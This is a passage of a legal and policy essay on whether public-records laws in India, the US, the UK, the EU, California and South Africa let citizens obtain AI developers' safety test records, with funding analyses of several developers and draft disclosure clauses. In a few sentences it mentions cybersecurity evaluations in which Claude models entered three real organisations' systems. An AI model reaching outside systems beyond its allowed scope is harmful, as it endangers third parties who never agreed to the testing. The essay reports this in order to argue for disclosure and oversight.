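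The Bombay decision is still hard to defend. The securities laws let SEBI inspect stock exchanges and call for information from them, and the Bombay judges accepted that SEBI had the power to ask for information. The two cases are consistent if the Bombay requesters wanted SEBI to assemble new information, since Ramachandran named two existing documents. If the Bombay requesters also asked for existing documents, the Kerala result should prevail, because Supreme Court rulings bind every High Court. SCC Online describes an earlier ruling on Maharashtra's co-operatives law that also interpreted section 2(f) to cover records a society must supply to its supervising authority.

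Jawahar Lal applied eight times between September 2021 and August 2023 for electric meters that he never received. He then asked the Delhi Electricity Regulatory Commission which of the distributor's employees had handled his applications. The regulator refused, citing a 2009 Delhi High Court order that it could not use its regulatory powers merely to answer RTI requests. The Central Information Commission upheld the refusal in *Jawahar Lal vs Delhi Electricity Regulatory Commission* (2025), which recounts the dispute. A Delhi customer who asked today for an identified document could cite the Kerala case against the 2009 order, though the regulator would no doubt point out that no distributor was a party to that case.

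In the Jawahar Lal case, the commissioner also advised the government to make RTI duties a condition of the distributors' next licences. The current ones expire in 2028 or 2029. Distributors would then answer requests themselves, which would avoid the dispute about what a regulator must collect. This approach works only if the company needs something from the government.

### The American rule

Since *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), United States law has taken the same position as the Bombay judges. A group of private doctors and scientists had run a long study of diabetes treatments with about $15 million in federal grants. Their results suggested that some diabetes drugs raised the risk of death from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration proposed warning labels. Other doctors doubted the findings and requested the raw data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal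 public-records law. The data came to more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients.

The government had a contractual right to obtain the data but had never exercised it. The US Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the data were not "agency records" because no agency had created or obtained them, and that the right to obtain them was not enough. Justice Brennan, in dissent, worried that the public could not judge a government decision if the evidence for it stayed in private hands.

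Congress made a limited exception in 1998, when Senator Richard Shelby added a provision to a spending bill requiring the Office of Management and Budget to open data from federally funded research to FOIA requests. The push came largely from critics of air-pollution rules that relied on a Harvard study whose data were not public. Scientists objected that opponents of regulation would use the law to harass them and that patients would lose their privacy.

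The office's 1999 rule covers only data behind published findings that a federal agency has used to develop an action with the force of law. It excludes drafts, peer reviews, trade secrets and private medical information. But when a request meets those conditions, the agency must get the data from the researcher. So American law sometimes requires an agency to collect records for a requester, in the situation that had troubled Brennan.

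Applied to AI, the rule would cover a university that tested models on a federal grant, provided that it published the findings and an agency based a regulation on them. It would not cover tests that a developer paid for itself, even if a regulation relied on the results. A legislature could close that gap with a similar rule that opens to records requests any safety test a government cites as a reason for a binding decision, whoever paid for it.

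### What AI safety bodies hold and can demand

Several governments now have an office that deals with frontier developers. Their powers vary, and so does the public's access to what they learn.

| Body | How it obtains developers' records | What a requester can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements | Records it has created or obtained, under FOIA |
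| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Information its parent department holds, under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents, and a voluntary code | Documents in the European Commission's possession |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Reports that state law requires | Not the reports themselves, which the law exempts |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Co-operation | Information the institute or its parent ministry holds, under the RTI Act |

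**United States.** FOIA applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models for testing. The center's notes and test results are agency records because its staff created them, and so are documents that a developer sends and the center keeps. The agency could still withhold commercial secrets. Under *Forsham*, FOIA does not cover the developer's internal red-team reports and logs unless the center obtains copies.

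Copying section 2(f) into American law would change little here, because the center has no statutory power over developers that a requester could invoke. It can test some models without permission, as it did in 2025 when it evaluated downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody had given it documents in confidence for that evaluation, and it published the results.

**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also depends on developers' consent. British law covers information that a public authority holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. A contractor's notes on a test the institute commissioned could therefore be covered, but a developer's notes on its own test would not be, because the developer holds them for itself. Some results become public without a request. In late 2024, the institute and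 its American counterpart published reports on their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

In both countries, disclosing developers' records could lead developers to share fewer of them. If a tribunal ordered the British institute to release a developer's confidential report, that developer could stop sending reports, and others might do the same. Officials would therefore have a sincere reason to resist requests, and a tribunal might well accept it. This is the best reason to give a safety institute the legal power to demand records before the public gains a right to see them. A developer legally required to provide reports could not retaliate by withholding the next one.

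The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The American and British bodies lack this power. The Commission can also evaluate a model in some circumstances. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that signed the related code of practice also agreed to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models.

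The EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation covers documents that an institution holds, whether it drew them up or received them. EU residents can therefore ask for a safety report that the AI Office has received, although the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. They cannot make the office demand a report it doesn't have. Representative Casar, for example, tried by letter to get the prompts and reasoning traces from Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents. The AI Office could require Anthropic to produce them if it needed them to check compliance, but the regulation would not cover them until the office had received them.

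A clause like section 2(f) would make more difference in the EU than in Britain or America, because the Commission already has the power to demand records. A developer would adapt the Muppathadam bank's argument and say that the Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess compliance, and that a citizen's curiosity is not such a need. The citizen could reply, as the Kerala judges did, that an official often has to see a document to know whether there is a compliance problem. But the developer would have a reasonable chance of winning, because the Commission's power under the AI Act is tied more closely to a purpose than a general right to inspect a society's books is.

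California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. These are among the most useful safety records any government collects. The internal-use summaries may describe systems like Anthropic's Model 2 before the public knows they exist. The 2025 statute that created both kinds of record also exempted them from the California Public Records Act. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

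Exempting a whole class of documents is simpler than reviewing each report, and developers may write more candidly if they know that nobody outside the government will read their reports. But officials then cannot release even a harmless report in response to a request, and no tribunal can weigh the public interest in a particular incident. In *Mistry*, the court took the opposite approach to bank inspections, where the reports can also alarm the public and embarrass a company.

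India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is plainly a public authority. Section 2(f) of the Right to Information Act would let citizens ask the ministry for any developer's records that it can access under another law, but India has no AI statute that gives the institute such access.

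CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, can call for information from companies under the Information Technology Act. Its 2022 directions also require organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Before November 2023, a requester could have tried to use section 2(f) of the RTI Act to get an AI company's incident records through CERT-In. That month, the government added CERT-In to the list of security and intelligence organisations exempt from the Act, except for information about allegations of corruption or human-rights violations.

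There is little public evidence of how any of these bodies respond to requests for developers' own test records. In March 2025, New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the technology secretary Peter Kyle's official conversations with ChatGPT from the British institute's parent department. The department already had those records and no company had given them in confidence, so the release provides little evidence of how it would treat a developer's red-team report.

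### Writing a duty to collect

The Indian litigation over uncollected records turned on what Parliament left out. Section 2(f) describes private bodies' records as information without telling the regulator to go and get them, and it does not explain what happens when the regulator's power has conditions. A law on AI testing could settle both points in one clause:

> If a regulator receives a request for an identified safety record and has the legal power to demand that record from a developer, it must obtain the record within ten working days, whether or not it has opened an inquiry. It must then decide the request as if it had held the record from the start.

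With this wording, SEBI's objection would fail because the duty to collect would be explicit. The reference to an inquiry would defeat the Muppathadam bank's main argument. The last few words would keep the exemptions in place, so a developer could still object to the release of dangerous or commercially sensitive passages. But the clause would have no effect in a country whose regulator has no power to demand safety records, so the legislature would have to grant that power as well.

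A duty to collect could also overwhelm a regulator. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 test runs, and a regulator that had to collect and read every transcript would have little time for its main job. Limiting the duty to "identified" records reduces this problem. A requester could ask for the transcripts of the three runs that reached real organisations, or for the report that summarised the review, but could not demand every record. Requesters would need to know which records exist, so the law should also require developers to publish an index of their safety records, like the list that section 4 of the RTI Act requires.

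## Classifying AI developers under these tests

Section 2(h) of the RTI Act would probably cover very few AI developers and would miss the ones with the most capable models. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme to build up domestic AI. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, gets most of its money from government ministries. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has a contract with the US Department of Defense.

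The fourth case is Sarvam again, now as a supplier to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the Aadhaar identity-number system. This assessment excludes Sarvam's subsidy to test whether helping to run a government service can by itself make a company a public authority.

No court or commission appears to have ruled on any of these developers, so the classifications below are predictions based on rulings about colleges, co-operatives and other bodies.

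| Developer | Constituted by government | Owned | Controlled | Substantially financed | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | No | No; a 1–2% stake was expected | Probably not | Probably not in 2026; arguable for 2025 | Private body | Moderate |
| BharatGen | Probably not | Arguable, through public institutes | Arguable, through public institutes | Yes | Public authority | High |
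| OpenAI | No | No | No | No | Private body | Very high |
| Sarvam as UIDAI's supplier, without the subsidy | No | No | Probably not | No, if UIDAI pays a fair price | Private body, though UIDAI must answer requests | High |

### Sarvam AI

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. Much of its support for developers is time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips they use to train models. Sarvam received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about six months, then the largest allocation, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*.

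Reports differ on how much of the cost of Sarvam's project the government paid. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40%. But its headline, like Inc42's, says start-ups building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) would get a 100% subsidy. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution*, published by the government's Press Information Bureau in February 2026, puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at Rs 246.72 crore. That is almost exactly the full project cost, so the government probably paid all of it.

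Even the whole bill may understate the benefit, because the public-share fraction values a service at its market price. Running 4,096 GPUs for six months uses about 18 million GPU-hours, so the bill is roughly Rs 137 an hour. Inc42 reports that the IT ministry put the price elsewhere in the world at $2.30 to $3 an hour. VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) converts $234 million to Rs 2,210 crore, or about Rs 94.4 to the dollar. At that rate, the world price is Rs 217 to Rs 283 an hour, and Sarvam's GPU time was worth between Rs 390 crore and Rs 510 crore. The government's Digital India website advertises Rs 65 an hour, but that price is subsidised, so it can't be used as the market price.

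Sarvam's private funding is easier to count. In June 2026 it raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from the Indian technology company HCLTech (CNA, *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million*, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia joined a further $75 million round in August (Kanchwala, *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*, 2026). The two rounds total $309 million, or about Rs 2,918 crore.

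| How the computing is valued | Public support (Rs crore) | Private capital (Rs crore) | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 40% | 99 | 2,918 | 99 ÷ 3,017 = 3% |
| Whole official bill | 247 | 2,918 | 247 ÷ 3,165 = 8% |
| World price, low | 390 | 2,918 | 390 ÷ 3,308 = 12% |
| World price, high | 510 | 2,918 | 510 ÷ 3,428 = 15% |

The data company Tracxn counts more private money, $345 million in 2026, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Using that total lowers every share in the table by less than 1.5 percentage points. Including Sarvam's sales, which the table leaves out, would lower them further.

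A commissioner would probably call Sarvam a private body today, because a 15% share is far below the D.A.V. colleges' 40–44%, and a company with nearly Rs 3,000 crore of private capital would not struggle to exist without the GPUs. A requester would still have two decent arguments against that, both from the 2019 judgment on those colleges.

One factor is the size of the sum. The Supreme Court thought that hundreds of crores might count as substantial financing even if they were a modest share of a body's funding. Sarvam's Rs 247 crore is in that range, and it is fourteen times the largest annual grant to any of the D.A.V. institutions.

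The other concerns timing, because the fraction is supposed to use figures from one year, but the government allocated the GPUs in 2025 and the private rounds in the table came in 2026. If Sarvam had Rs 370 crore (about $39 million) of other resources in the year it used the GPUs, its public share for that year was 247 ÷ 617, or 40%. A requester could also compare the GPUs to a college's cheap land, if Sarvam could not have trained its models without them. Sarvam would answer that GPU time, unlike land, is gone once used. But Sarvam still has the models it trained with that time, and investors paid for those models.

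In return, the government received debentures (a form of debt) that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that the government expected to own 1–2% of the company. At the June valuation, Rs 247 crore would buy about 1.7%, so the government may have received shares worth roughly what it spent. Sarvam could say that it sold shares at a fair price and took no subsidy. The reply, as with Delhi's electricity distributors, is that an investment is also financing.

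A 1–2% stake is no evidence of ownership and gives little influence over who runs the company. A right to appoint directors would matter much more than the percentage, but Free Press Journal does not mention one. Being chosen by the IndiaAI Mission as one of twelve organisations to build foundation models does not make Sarvam an "authority" either. Unlike a stock exchange, Sarvam did not need official recognition to operate, and it gained no power to penalise other businesses.

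Confidence in the verdict is only moderate because these figures may omit some public support. The mission's call for proposals, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, let applicants combine the mission's funding with grants from state governments and other ministries. Sarvam is also working with Odisha on a 50-megawatt computing hub and with Tamil Nadu on a research park that includes a 20-megawatt data centre. The Press Information Bureau does not give either state's contribution. If a state supplied Sarvam with land or electricity below the market price, the discount would count as public support.

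### BharatGen

BharatGen's funding leaves much less room for argument. According to the Department of Science and Technology's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen*, the department allocated Rs 235 crore through a technology hub at IIT Bombay and the IT ministry added Rs 1,058 crore under the IndiaAI Mission, for a total of Rs 1,293 crore. Kanchwala (2026), in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, gives the IndiaAI allocation as Rs 988.6 crore and calls the total unsettled. That figure would put the total at about Rs 1,224 crore.

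The difference does not affect the result. For the public share to fall to 40%, BharatGen would need about Rs 1,940 crore of other income over the same period, or Rs 1,835 crore on the lower figure. IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* explains that the project planned to start earning licence fees in 2026 so that it could eventually do without government grants. If the fees came to Rs 100 crore, the public share would still be 1,293 ÷ 1,393, or 93%. Some of the allocated money may not have been paid out, but even a quarter of it, Rs 323 crore, would be more than three times the assumed fees.

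BharatGen also meets the stricter dependence test from the Kerala judgment. It is still planning how to operate without grants, so it presumably needs them.

The other tests are harder to apply, though BharatGen has to meet only one. The consortium set up a not-for-profit company, the BharatGen Technology Foundation, to run the project. As with Kerala's co-operatives, registration alone does not make the foundation a creation of statute. Public institutes lead the consortium, so a requester could argue that the government owns or controls the foundation through them. Delhi's distributors are disputing a similar question about shares held by state enterprises. The outcome for BharatGen would depend on who the foundation's members are and who appoints its directors.

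Its new advisory board is weak evidence of government control. The eight members include two retired deputy chiefs of the armed forces and Ashish Chauhan, who runs the National Stock Exchange, which is in court trying to avoid the RTI Act. Kanchwala reports that the board has no stated power to approve or block decisions.

A requester could avoid arguing about the foundation's status by applying to IIT Bombay, which already answers RTI requests. A CIC decision of April 2026, published on Indian Kanoon, names the institute as the respondent. The institute would have to consider releasing any BharatGen records it holds, such as grant reports or test results that its researchers produced.

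Neither approach guarantees much disclosure. In another case on Indian Kanoon, IIT Kanpur refused a request for most of its agreements to transfer technology to industry because it said they contained trade secrets and intellectual property. BharatGen could say the same about its licences. It also develops versions of its models with companies, which may jointly own the results. If a partner tested its own version and kept the report, BharatGen might have nothing to release.

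### OpenAI

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. OpenAI's award had come a month earlier. The ceiling is the most the government may spend, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. HigherGov, a database of American government contracts, still showed a total of $2.0 million in a record last updated in March 2026.

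OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. This figure projects recent sales over a full year, so it is only an estimate of what the company will earn. It is good enough for the comparison:

- Whole ceiling paid in one year: $200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.4%
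- Amount committed: $2 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.004%

OpenAI does not depend on the contract either. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, or nearly $150 million a day, so the full $200 million would cover less than a day and a half of losses.

Counting the whole payment as financing raises these percentages, which favors the requester. If a ministry pays Rs 10 crore for laptops worth Rs 10 crore, the seller is no better off than if it had sold them to anyone else. The ministry has supported the seller only if it overpaid. A grant to a college is different because the college owes the government no goods of equal value in return. If the public-share fraction counted ordinary purchases, a stationery supplier that sold mainly to schools could become a public authority.

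Research contracts are harder to classify. OpenAI describes its contract as a pilot to identify and prototype uses of AI in defence administration, from health care for service members to cyber defence. The money came from a research and development budget, according to HigherGov's record. A company that develops a prototype at public expense may keep the expertise and use it in products for other customers. The part of the payment that funds this expertise looks like support, and a tribunal could reasonably count it that way if the sum was large. This makes no practical difference for OpenAI, since even the contract's full ceiling is 0.4%.

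More simply, the contract would not bring OpenAI under India's law because section 2(h) refers to funds from the "appropriate Government", which section 2(a) defines as the central government or a state government in India. Even if the Pentagon supplied half of OpenAI's income, none of that money would count under the RTI Act. This makes sense for a law meant to hold Indian governments to account, because American taxpayers' money is for American institutions to supervise. American law would be unlikely to treat OpenAI as a public body either, since even large federal grants did not make the doctors' group in *Forsham* an agency.

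### Sarvam as a supplier to Aadhaar

UIDAI chose Sarvam to add voice interaction, support in ten languages and fraud alerts to Aadhaar services. According to the Press Information Bureau, the system will run on UIDAI's secure premises and give people feedback as they enrol. Someone whose enrolment fails because the software misrecognised their speech or flagged them for possible fraud cannot go to a rival identity authority.

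None of this makes Sarvam a public authority, because the definition in section 2(h) does not depend on the function a body performs. UIDAI presumably sets security rules and specifications for the work, but a customer's instructions about one project do not give it control of the company's management. If UIDAI pays a fair price, it is buying a service and not financing Sarvam.

The narrower function test that would suit Delhi's electricity distributors would probably not cover Sarvam either. Aadhaar applicants have no alternative, but UIDAI runs the service and has the legal power to accept or reject them. The answer might change if UIDAI's staff approved every fraud alert without reviewing it, because Sarvam's software would then be making the decision in practice. A tribunal would need evidence of how often the staff disagreed with the software.

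For now, a citizen would do better to ask UIDAI, which is a public authority because a statute established it. A citizen could request the contract, the results of any acceptance tests, the error rate in each language, and the number of fraud alerts that turned out to be wrong. The system runs on UIDAI's premises, so its logs should be there too, and UIDAI could not easily claim that only Sarvam has them. Sarvam could object that some of the material is commercially confidential.

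Tests that Sarvam ran in its own offices before delivery are harder to get. UIDAI would have them only if it had asked for copies or the contract entitled it to them. The regulator route in section 2(f) requires access under another "law", and a contractual right to see a document may not qualify. How much the public can learn about the model could therefore depend on the wording of the contract, so a government customer has good reason to insist on receiving the test reports.

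### Whether the law should treat developers as public bodies

A legislature could change these results by amending section 2(h) or writing a wider definition. There appears to be no published proposal to bring AI developers as a class under the RTI Act or any other general public-records law. The arguments for and against covering them therefore have to come from disputes about other bodies and from how developers are funded.

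The most familiar argument for disclosure is public funding. Indian taxpayers paid for Sarvam's GPUs and most of BharatGen's budget, so they can fairly ask whether the resulting models work and how they fail. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had identified twenty model proposals for support, twelve large and eight small, according to Deccan Chronicle. The argument is weaker when the link to public money is weaker. It gives taxpayers a strong claim to the test results of a model they paid for, a weaker claim to those of a later model that private investors financed, and no claim on a developer that never took a subsidy.

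Dependence is a stronger argument for disclosure with some systems than with others. People who must use Aadhaar cannot leave if the software works badly for them, and the electricity distributors have no competitors. A person who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, at least while several companies offer similar products, so competition gives developers some reason to publish good safety evidence. A business that has built its products around one company's model is in between, because it can switch, but switching may be expensive.

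The argument from risk to outsiders is stronger than either, because competition cannot solve the problem. A large customer can refuse to buy a model until it has seen the test results, but someone who falls ill because a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen may never have bought anything from the developer and had no chance to bargain. The three organisations whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had not arranged the testing that put them at risk. Outsiders will have a right to see safety records only if a law gives them one.

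Opponents can reply that chemical plants also endanger their neighbours, and governments manage that danger through safety rules and reporting duties without making the plants public authorities. This is a good argument against full coverage. A public authority in India must publish its employees' pay and answer requests about almost anything, and a model's potential to help a terrorist is no reason to make its developer publish salaries. But the comparison supports a narrower duty to disclose safety information, which governments often impose on dangerous plants.

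The most common objection would probably be that developers are privately funded. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors when it went public in November 2026. That is over 400 times the ceiling on its defence contract. The objection fully answers the argument from public money but not the argument from risk, because a bystander is in the same danger whether a pension fund or a ministry paid for the model.

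A funding test could also discourage developers from accepting public support. Sarvam's Rs 247 crore subsidy is about 11% of what it raised in June 2026 alone. Once it had such investors, it could have replaced the subsidy with private money and avoided the Act. A university laboratory could not do this, so the law would cover developers that need public help but miss those that can afford to refuse it.

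The size of this effect is uncertain. Rs 247 crore is about $26 million, a lot to give up merely to avoid answering requests. A developer would probably take the money if it expected only some extra paperwork, but might refuse it if it expected to lose valuable trade secrets. Clear protection for trade secrets would therefore reduce the incentive to refuse, but some information would go undisclosed.

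A funding test also has a more basic flaw, which is that the least subsidised developer may pose the greatest risk.

BharatGen's public share is above 90%, and its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Sarvam, with a public share of 15% or less, plans a trillion-parameter model, according to Das. OpenAI, with 0.4% or less, has the most capable models of the three. Parameter counts are a crude guide to danger, and three developers are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a law that used section 2(h) to identify dangerous models would cover BharatGen first and would not cover OpenAI at all.

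The funding test suits a law about how governments spend money. A law about dangerous models has to select developers in some other way, for example by their revenue or the computing power they use.

### Making disclosure a condition of public money

A government that does not want to redefine public bodies can still ask for safety records through a disclosure clause in each grant agreement or purchase contract. In many cases, this would not require a new statute. If the IndiaAI Mission added such a clause to its standard agreement, the clause could cover all twenty proposals it is supporting.

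The mission already attaches conditions. Its call for proposals provided for paying developers in stages as they reached agreed milestones, and for the government to take shares later by mutual consent. The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, has said the models it sponsors will be publicly available, and Sarvam has agreed to release its models openly, Outlook Business reports. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model they can download, but they cannot learn from it what the developer's tests found, which problems the developer decided to leave unfixed, or what went wrong after release.

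A useful clause would require the developer to give the ministry its evaluation results and risk assessment before release, and a report on any serious incident afterwards. Once the ministry had those documents, a citizen could request them under the RTI Act. This avoids the dispute between the Bombay and Kerala courts over whether a regulator must collect records it does not have. Members of the public are not parties to the contract and usually could not enforce it, but a citizen could enforce the ministry's duty under the Act.

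Paying in stages gives the ministry a simple sanction. If it had held back a tenth of Sarvam's support until the final test report arrived, about Rs 25 crore would have depended on that report. The ministry would have less leverage after the last payment, and many incidents happen only once people start using a model. The agreement could therefore require the developer to repay part of the support if it failed to report an incident that occurred within, say, three years of release.

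The clause should also specify which later models it covers. The National Sports Governance Act 2025 limits a sports body's duty to its use of the grant, and similar wording for AI would encourage developers to make small changes to a subsidised model and call it new. The clause could reasonably cover any model the developer builds from the subsidised one. It should not cover models the developer trains from scratch with private money, or the grant would start to have the same discouraging effect as full coverage.

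Ministries may not enforce such clauses eagerly. The government wants Sarvam to succeed, and the home minister, Amit Shah, has cited it as an example of why "the future belongs to India". If the debentures convert, the government will also be a shareholder and could lose money when a bad test result becomes public. The stake would be small, so avoiding embarrassment is probably a stronger motive than money. If the reports also went to a separate public body, the ministry would find it harder to ignore a missing one.

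Purchase contracts offer more leverage when the government is an important customer. UIDAI could refuse to deploy a voice system until Sarvam supplied the error rates for all ten languages, and Sarvam would have good reason to comply because Aadhaar is a prominent customer. The Pentagon has less leverage over OpenAI because it had committed only $2 million under their contract, which a company with $50 billion in annualised revenue could forgo. Many records of defence work would be secret anyway. A clause in civilian purchase contracts might achieve more. CDAO said it was working with the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the federal government, and a developer would be more reluctant to give up that whole market.

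No condition of this kind can bind a developer that takes no grants and sells nothing to the government. If such a company trained a dangerous model, the public could get its safety records only under a statute that covered the company directly or gave a regulator the power to demand them.

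## Naming the covered companies in the statute

A legislature can avoid arguments about funding and control by writing private companies into the statute. South Africa did this for almost every company in 2000, when it gave people a right to request company records that they need. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws specifically for AI developers, which mainly require them to publish documents and report to government.

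### South Africa's right to private records

South Africa's Constitution gives everyone access to information that another person holds if it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". Parliament put this into effect with the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA). Under PAIA, any company counts as a private body, whether or not it takes public money or performs a public function. So does an individual or partnership that carries on a business.

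A requester sends a standard form and a fee to the head of the company. The form must identify the record, name the right the requester wants to exercise or protect, and explain why they need the record for that purpose. The head has thirty days to decide and may extend this once by up to thirty more. If the head doesn't reply in time, the request counts as refused. The requester can then complain to the Information Regulator, which began handling these complaints in 2021 and can order release. If that fails, the requester can go to court.

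Indian officials may not ask why someone wants a record, but a request to a South African company fails unless the requester gives a good reason. In *Clutchco v Davis* (2005), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that a requester must show that the record would be more than useful, but need not show that it is indispensable. The court applied this test strictly a year later in *Unitas Hospital v Van Wyk*, where a widow considering suing a private hospital over her husband's death requested a report on nursing conditions there. The majority refused her request because she already knew enough to bring her claim and could seek the report after suing.

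Neighbours of a steelworks did better. In December 2011 the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance asked ArcelorMittal South Africa for its environmental master plan, an internal document on pollution at its Vanderbijlpark plant. The group relied on the constitutional right to an environment that does not harm people's health. ArcelorMittal objected that the group was trying to act as a second regulator. In November 2014 the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the company to release the plan, reasoning that environmental law provides for public participation in protecting the environment, and that people need information to take part.

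The two cases suggest who could use a PAIA-style right against an AI developer. A company hacked by a model could say that it needed the logs to decide whether and whom to sue, although it would have to explain why it could not wait for the lawsuit to get them. People at risk from a model could try the neighbours' argument, but they would need a right to safety as well established as the South African right to a healthy environment. A researcher who only wanted to check a developer's statistics would probably fail.

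PAIA also has a rule well suited to safety testing. A company may withhold trade secrets and other commercial information, but it may not use that ground to withhold the results of product or environmental tests that would reveal a serious risk to public safety or the environment. The rule does not cover preliminary tests done to develop a testing method, and an AI developer would no doubt describe many of its evaluations as preliminary.

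### Adding political parties

The first attempt to find out who funded South Africa's political parties failed because of PAIA's need requirement. In 2005 the High Court in Cape Town refused the Institute for Democracy in South Africa's request for the parties' donation records because the institute had not shown that it needed them to exercise any right.

My Vote Counts, a campaign group, then asked the Constitutional Court to order Parliament to pass a law on party funding. It lost in 2015 by seven votes to four. The majority held that PAIA was already the law meant to give effect to the right to information, so the group had to challenge PAIA itself. It did, and in June 2018 the court ruled in its favour. The judges held that citizens need to know who funds a party if they are to cast an informed vote. They declared PAIA invalid to the extent that it did not provide for parties and independent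 candidates to create, preserve and disclose records of their private funding, and gave Parliament eighteen months to correct it.

South Africa's Parliament added political parties to the definition of a private body in the Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA). It also required each party to record donations above a set threshold, make the records available every quarter and keep them for at least five years. These duties took effect in April 2021. India's Central Information Commission had tried to reach a similar result by interpreting a general definition, but the parties ignored its ruling.

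Parliament's amendment named the parties and also required them to keep donation records, because a right to request those records is of little use if a party can avoid creating them. An AI developer that expected requests might likewise stop writing candid risk assessments, and only a duty to write assessments would prevent that.

### How South African companies have complied

No complete count exists of how often companies release or refuse records, because PAIA allows private bodies to report their request figures to the regulator but does not require them to. Court cases are a biased sample because they involve only records that companies did not hand over. But they show how much a determined company can slow the process. The Vaal group waited almost three years for a judgment on a document it had identified by name.

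PAIA also requires companies to publish a manual that lists the kinds of records they hold and explains how to request them. Ministers repeatedly exempted most private companies from this duty, and the last exemption ran until the end of 2021. For two decades, people had a right to request records from thousands of companies without a guide to what those records were. An AI law would cover perhaps a few dozen firms, so a legislature would have much less excuse for postponing the manuals.

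### Who the AI statutes cover

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Developers that pass only the computing threshold have lighter duties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

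New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now closely follows California's law. It originally covered models that both passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's definition of a covered model. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a similar law.

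The EU's AI Act covers every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whatever its revenue. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

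| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | Over 10^25 for the heavier duties, plus designation |
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | Heavier duties for large developers | None |
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Risk management documents | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
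| Sent only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; disclosure statements | Full safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
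| Public requests for filings | Barred for incident and internal-use reports | Possible under state law, subject to its exemptions | Possible for documents the Commission holds, subject to exceptions |

### What developers must publish

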